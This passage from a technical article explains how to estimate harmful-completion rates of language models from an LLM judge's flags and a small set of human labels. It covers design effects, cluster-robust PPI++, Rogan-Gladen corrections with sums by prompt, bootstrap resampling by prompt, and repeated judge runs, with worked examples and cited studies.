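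An ICC of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured an ICC of 0.258. At that ICC, its 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent answers would have.

Adding prompts therefore helps much more than adding completions per prompt. Five completions on each of 2,000 prompts would be as informative as about 4,500 independent completions, three times the figure for 20 completions on each of 500 prompts. All of these figures concern the rate on prompts like the 500 in general. If only the rate on a fixed benchmark matters, the variation between its prompts is not sampling error, provided that people label some completions from every prompt.

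Clustering can help when evaluators compare two models on the same prompts, because the effect of a prompt that is hard for both models cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore compares models within each prompt and applies the design effect only to comparisons between different sets of prompts. The judge's errors also cancel if it misclassifies both models' answers to a prompt in the same way.

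### The judge's error rates have a design effect too

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies the design effect to a classifier's own error rates. Anglin's examples are texts by the same person, but the arithmetic is the same for completions from the same prompt. The ICC then measures how similar the judge's mistakes are within a prompt, and k counts only the completions used to calculate the error rate.

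Suppose the 500 labels in the example cover every completion from 25 prompts, and that false flags have an ICC of 0.3. Each prompt has about 19 harmless completions, so the 475 harmless labels give about as much information as 74 independent ones. If only 75 of the 500 prompts ever produce harmful completions, about four of the 25 labelled prompts will supply all 25 harmful completions. With the same ICC for misses, those 25 give about as much information as nine independent completions.

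With few prompts, the variance estimate is itself unreliable. Anglin tests an adjustment that multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding cutoff from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of clusters. For 25 prompts, t is 2.06, which lowers the effective sample size from 74 to 67. The 95% interval for the judge's 4% false-positive rate then runs from 1.3% to 11.7%, whereas treating the 475 labels as independent gives 2.6% to 6.2%.

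Anglin tested the adjustment in simulations with an average accuracy of 90%, an ICC of about 0.1 and about 30 texts per person. With 20 people, 95% intervals covered the true value 93.0% of the time using the design effect alone and 94.7% of the time using the t adjustment too.

### Ten prompts that always mislead the judge

A design effect accounts only for errors that happen to appear in the labelled prompts. Suppose a judge catches every harmful completion but also flags every completion on 10 of the 425 prompts that never produce harmful completions. If it makes no other errors, its false-positive rate is about 2%, and with a true rate of 5%, it flags 7% of all completions.

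If people label every completion on 25 randomly chosen prompts, the chance that all ten misleading prompts are among the other 475 is

(475/500) × (474/499) × … × (466/491) ≈ 0.60.

The possible results are:

| Misleading prompts among the 25 | Probability | Measured false-positive rate | PPI estimate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | about 7% |
| 1 | 32% | about 4% | about 3% |
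| 2 or more | 8% | 8% or more | −1% or less |

The measured rate is right on average, but it is never close to the true 2% in any sample. In the most likely case, the judge agrees with all 500 human labels, so neither PPI nor Rogan-Gladen corrects anything. Their simple formulas give a 95% interval of about 6.5% to 7.5%. Allowing for the clustering of the flags widens it to roughly 5.4% to 8.6%, which still excludes the true rate. PPI++ helps little, because it gives nearly full weight to a judge with no visible errors.

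Labeling one completion from each of the 500 prompts takes the same labeling effort and covers all ten misleading prompts. The judge's measured average error is then exactly 2 points, and PPI gives an estimate of 5%. A random sample of 500 completions, like the one in the running example, comes fairly close to this, covering about 320 prompts and typically six of the misleading ones.

### False entries on the list of worst prompts

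Developers also look at rates for single prompts to find requests that a model handles badly. In this example, the ten misleading prompts rank highest, each with a flagged rate of 100%, although the model behaved well on all of them. The 75 prompts that actually draw out harm rank below them, with flagged rates of around 33%.

The false flags also exaggerate how much prompts differ. The variance of the rates between prompts is 0.0142 by human labels and 0.0318 by the judge's flags. Under the flagged-rate equation, a judge with the same error rates on every prompt would instead shrink the variance, multiplying the true value by J², which is 0.58 for the judge in the running example. An evaluator who has only the flags cannot tell whether they overstate or understate the variation.

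Correcting each prompt's rate with pooled error rates doesn't fix the list. With a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 2.1%, Rogan-Gladen leaves 100% unchanged, lowers 33% to 32%, and lowers 0% to −2%. The corrected rates average exactly 5%, so the overall estimate is right, but the ten misleading prompts stay at the top of the list. Applying the same correction to every prompt cannot change their order, as with two models that share a calibration set. This is also true of PPI.

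Evaluators can tell which entries are false only by having people label completions from those prompts. Reading two or three completions from each of the top ten prompts would be enough here. Evaluators should keep these labels out of the random calibration set, or weight them, because they chose the prompts based on the judge's flags rather than at random.

### Cluster-Robust PPI++

In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) adapt PPI++ to clustered data. They keep the formula for the estimate but change its standard error and λ. For completions, Y is the human label and F is the judge's label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

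For every prompt g, evaluators calculate two sums:

ε(g) = sum of (Y − θ) over the human-labelled completions

Z(g) = sum of (F − p) over the human-labelled completions − (m/n) × sum of (F − p) over the judge-only completions.

ε(g) is what the prompt adds to the error of the human-only estimate. Z(g) compares the prompt's flags in the calibration set with its flags in the judge-only set, scaled down by m/n because the judge-only set is larger. The error of the PPI++ estimate is approximately the total of ε(g) − λ·Z(g) over all prompts, divided by m. Its variance is

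Var(θ) ≈ (1/m²) × Σ [ ε(g) − λ·Z(g) ]².

The usual variance formula squares each completion's contribution and adds the squares. The clustered formula adds the contributions from each prompt first, then squares the total, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. For example, twenty errors of +1 on one prompt contribute 20² = 400 instead of 20.

The weight that minimises this variance is

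λ = Σ ε(g)·Z(g) / Σ Z(g)².

Since ε(g) depends on the estimate, evaluators first calculate the estimate with λ = 1, use it to find the sums and the new λ, and then recalculate the estimate.

Broska and Howes's method can be used when people have labelled only some of a prompt's completions. Ordinary PPI++ assumes that the calibration set and the judge-only set are independent, which fails when both contain completions from the same prompt. Earlier cluster-aware versions required people to label all of a cluster or none of it. Broska and Howes require only that the clusters are independent draws and that every completion within a prompt has the same chance of a human label, regardless of its content or the judge's label.

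For a misleading prompt, Z(g) depends heavily on how many of the completions people label. With p at 8.2%, as in the running example, if people label all 20 completions, Z(g) is 20 × 0.918, or 18.4, which is a very large contribution. If they label one and leave 19 to the judge, Z(g) is 0.918 − (500/9,500) × 19 × 0.918, which is zero because the false flags appear in the labelled and unlabelled sets in the same proportion and cancel.

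### Where to put 500 human labels

Broska and Howes also derive formulas for comparing labelling plans in advance. For the human-only estimate with k completions per prompt, their result amounts to a new design effect:

1 + (k − 1)·ICC·[ μ + η(1 − μ) ].

μ is the share of completions that people label. η is 1 if they label whole prompts and 0 if they choose completions at random. With μ at 5% and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7 for whole prompts but only about 1.3 for random completions.

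The table applies the method to the judge in the running example, with the 75 prompts that draw out harm one time in three. In one version, its errors are independent of the prompt. In the other, all its false flags fall on 40 prompts, where it flags half of the harmless completions. Both versions have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. The standard errors are in percentage points:

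| 500 human labels on | Human-only | PPI++, independent errors | PPI++, clustered false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All completions from 25 prompts | 2.52 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| Random completions | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One completion from each prompt | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The usual PPI++ formula gives 0.78 in every case, which is slightly too low when the labels are spread out. When whole prompts are labeled and false flags cluster, it is so low that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only a little over half the time.

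Clustered false flags nearly double the standard error of PPI++ when people label whole prompts, but don't increase it when the labels are spread across prompts. In the last row, the standard error is slightly lower than with independent errors, because false flags that recur every time a prompt is used cancel more completely.

The new λ matters mainly for whole prompts. If the judge's errors are independent, they largely average out over 20 completions, so the number of flags on a prompt predicts its number of harmful completions well. The best λ is then about 1.0, and keeping the usual 0.48 would raise the standard error from 1.22 to 1.68. If the false flags cluster, the best λ is 0.42.

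Spreading labels across more prompts takes more annotator time, because an annotator who has read one request can label several answers to it quickly. Estimating how strongly errors cluster also requires at least two labels on some prompts. Two labels on each of 250 prompts is a reasonable compromise, with a design effect of 1.3 if the ICC is 0.3.

### A test on television news

Broska and Howes tested the method on Japanese television news. People had marked which politicians appeared in 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts, and a face-recognition system had labelled the same frames. The target was the share of frames that show the sitting prime minister, which was 10.9%. Frames from the same broadcast resemble each other strongly, with an ICC of 0.71 for the prime minister's presence and 0.50 for the system's errors.

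In each of 2,500 simulation runs per setting, they drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement and revealed the human labels for part of the frames. The intervals from ordinary PPI++ were a third to a sixth as wide as the cluster-robust ones, and their coverage was 25% to 54%. Cluster-Robust PPI++ had a coverage of 93% to 95% in all settings but one. The typical errors, in percentage points, show what spreading the labels achieved:

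| Share of frames labelled | Whole broadcasts, human labels only | Whole broadcasts, Cluster-Robust PPI++ | Spread out, human labels only | Spread out, Cluster-Robust PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.18 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 15% | 1.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 45% | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With 5% of the data labelled by humans, spreading the labels across broadcasts and ignoring the system's predictions gave a smaller error than labelling whole broadcasts and using the best correction. When the labels were spread out, using the predictions as well reduced the error by 17% at that labelling rate, and by at most 5% at higher rates. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, and more labels on those broadcasts cannot remove it.

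The exception was the setting with 5% of broadcasts fully labelled, where coverage fell to 88% even with more than 100 labelled broadcasts. In a regression comparing two political eras, only about 15 labelled broadcasts came from the later era, and coverage for the difference between eras was 81%. The method has no small-sample correction yet, so its intervals would probably be too narrow with 25 fully labelled prompts.

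The planning formulas were accurate to within 5% in all 209 labelling plans that Broska and Howes simulated. However, they calculated the formulas' inputs from the complete human labels, whereas an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot. A small pilot can even produce a negative variance estimate.

### Rogan-Gladen with sums by prompt

The Rogan-Gladen estimate needs the same treatment. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to the estimator's usual variance formula. The sandwich estimator builds the variance from each observation's contribution to the estimate, and the bootstrap resamples both the main study and the validation data. Both methods extend easily to clustered data.

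For the sandwich approach, evaluators first work out how far each completion moves the estimate, its influence value. They multiply the completion's deviation from the relevant average by the slope from the variance formula, and divide by the number of completions in that average:

- A judge-only completion contributes (F − p) / (n·J).
- A harmless completion in the calibration set contributes (1 − θ)(1 − F − q0) / (m0·J).
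- A harmful completion in the calibration set contributes −θ(F − q1) / (m1·J).

In the running example, with an estimate of 5.5%, the values are:

| Completion | Influence on the estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Calibration set, false flag | −0.251 |
| Calibration set, true negative | +0.010 |
| Calibration set, miss | +0.232 |
| Calibration set, hit | −0.058 |
| Judge-only set, flagged | +0.013 |
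| Judge-only set, unflagged | −0.001 |

Squaring these values one by one and adding them up gives the familiar standard error of 1.3 points. To allow for clustering, evaluators add the values within each prompt to get a total D(g), and only then square:

Var(θ) ≈ Σ D(g)².

A fully labelled prompt with 20 false flags has a total of −5.0 points, which the usual formula would treat as 20 separate shifts of a quarter of a point. If people label only one of its completions and the judge flags the other 19, the total is −0.251 from the labelled completion plus 19 × 0.0127 from the others, or about −0.01. Spreading labels over prompts therefore protects Rogan-Gladen for the same reason it protects PPI++.

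To compare two models tested on the same prompts, evaluators can subtract one model's D(g) from the other's before squaring. This keeps the precision gained from sharing prompts. If both corrections use the same calibration labels, each model's D(g) must include the influence of those labels.

### The matching bootstrap

A bootstrap reaches the same goal without influence values:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random with replacement from the original 500. Each prompt brings along all its completions, judge labels and human labels, and a prompt drawn twice counts as two prompts.
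2. Recalculate the flagged rate, the sensitivity, the specificity and the corrected rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected rates as the interval.

Resampling must keep each prompt's human labels with it, because the judge's errors cluster by prompt, as its flags do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers can find errors planted in scientific papers. It resamples whole papers because errors in one paper share its style and subject, so a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch the others. *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy* evaluates software that checks videos of tuberculosis patients taking their medicine. It resampled the 992 patients, keeping each patient's videos together (7,237 in total), and recalculated sensitivity and specificity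 each time.

If the calibration set uses different prompts from the test set, evaluators should resample each set separately by prompt. Survey methods often account for clustering only in the main sample. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) extends Rogan-Gladen intervals to weighted surveys but treats sensitivity and specificity as simple binomial proportions. This assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for blood samples from separate people but not for 20 completions from each prompt.

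The bootstrap is also less reliable with few clusters. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, its coverage was 91.7%, even after Anglin added an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect label. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person, reached 94.7%, but its intervals were too wide with only three texts per person. For Rogan-Gladen, adding an imaginary prompt with one hit, one miss, one false flag and one true negative also ensures that every resample includes a harmful completion. This prompt should count only towards the judge's error rates.

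### A calibration set with 164 pairs from 32 papers

A study of AI reviewers shows how easily the calibration step escapes the clustering. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often two reviewers of a paper raise the same criticism. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The team corrected its results with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

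| Pairs of criticisms from | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

In their bootstrap, Kim and colleagues correctly resampled whole papers for the flagged rates. For the error rates, they drew sensitivity from a binomial distribution with 70 trials and specificity from one with 94, which treats the 164 hand-labelled pairs as independent. But the pairs came from only 32 papers, so many shared a paper. They also contained only 266 different criticisms, instead of the 328 that 164 pairs would contain without overlap, so some shared a criticism.

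The omission matters most for human reviewers. The three errors in 94 pairs give the corrected rate of 3.4% a standard error of about 2.1 points, which accounts for nearly all the width of the interval. If the 94 pairs were spread evenly over the 32 papers and the errors had an ICC of 0.3, the design effect would be about 1.6 and the standard error about 2.6 points. The actual ICC could be higher or lower, depending on whether the three errors came from one paper or from three. Resampling the 82 papers together with their hand-labelled pairs would account for this clustering.

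The study's finding that AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than human reviewers do would almost certainly hold, because the two intervals are far apart and a different specificity would move both corrected rates in the same direction. But the hand-labelled set contains no pairs from two human reviewers, so the 3.4% also depends on the untested assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for such pairs.

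### What running the judge again can average out

Evaluators sometimes run a judge several times on each completion and take the average or the majority verdict. This reduces errors that come from the judge's randomness. If a judge flags a borderline completion 60% of the time, a single run gives a yes or a no almost by chance, while the average of many runs is a stable score near 0.6 that PPI++ can use. Repeated runs don't help when the judge misclassifies a completion every time.

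Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much of a judge's error is repeatable. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged each answer to a set of reasoning questions ten times, deciding whether it matched the correct one. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs was 0.50 to 0.93 among items with the same true label. Ten runs therefore gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. As with panels of judges, this effective number of runs cannot exceed 1/ICC. For a judge with an ICC of 0.71, it is 1.35 with ten runs and would be 1.41 with an unlimited number.

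Majority voting therefore removes little bias. Zhang and Martinez simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15%, at a true rate of 30%. A single run overestimated the rate by about 7.5 points. Taking the majority verdict of ten runs removed the bias when the runs were independent, but left 6.6 points at an ICC of 0.5 and 7.2 points at 0.75. Evaluators who use a majority verdict need to measure that verdict's error rates on the calibration set, using the same number of runs.

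Repeated runs can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If a latent-class model assumes that runs are independent, consistency counts as accuracy. In 42 combinations of judge, instructions and dataset, such a model underestimated the judge's total error rate every time, and its 95% interval for the false-positive rate never contained the value from human labels. A version that allows for correlated runs did much better, with 90% coverage on the balanced set. But its intervals for the false-positive rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, so the repeated runs gave little information about the judge's errors.

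Adding a few human labels helped more. For judges that did better than chance, labelling a tenth of the items by hand cut the average error of the estimated rate from 12 points to 3. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole set.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Judging each of the 10,000 completions ten times would take 100,000 judge calls. The same number of calls could instead cover 20 completions from each of 5,000 prompts, which would make the effective sample ten times as large if evaluators can find that many suitable prompts.
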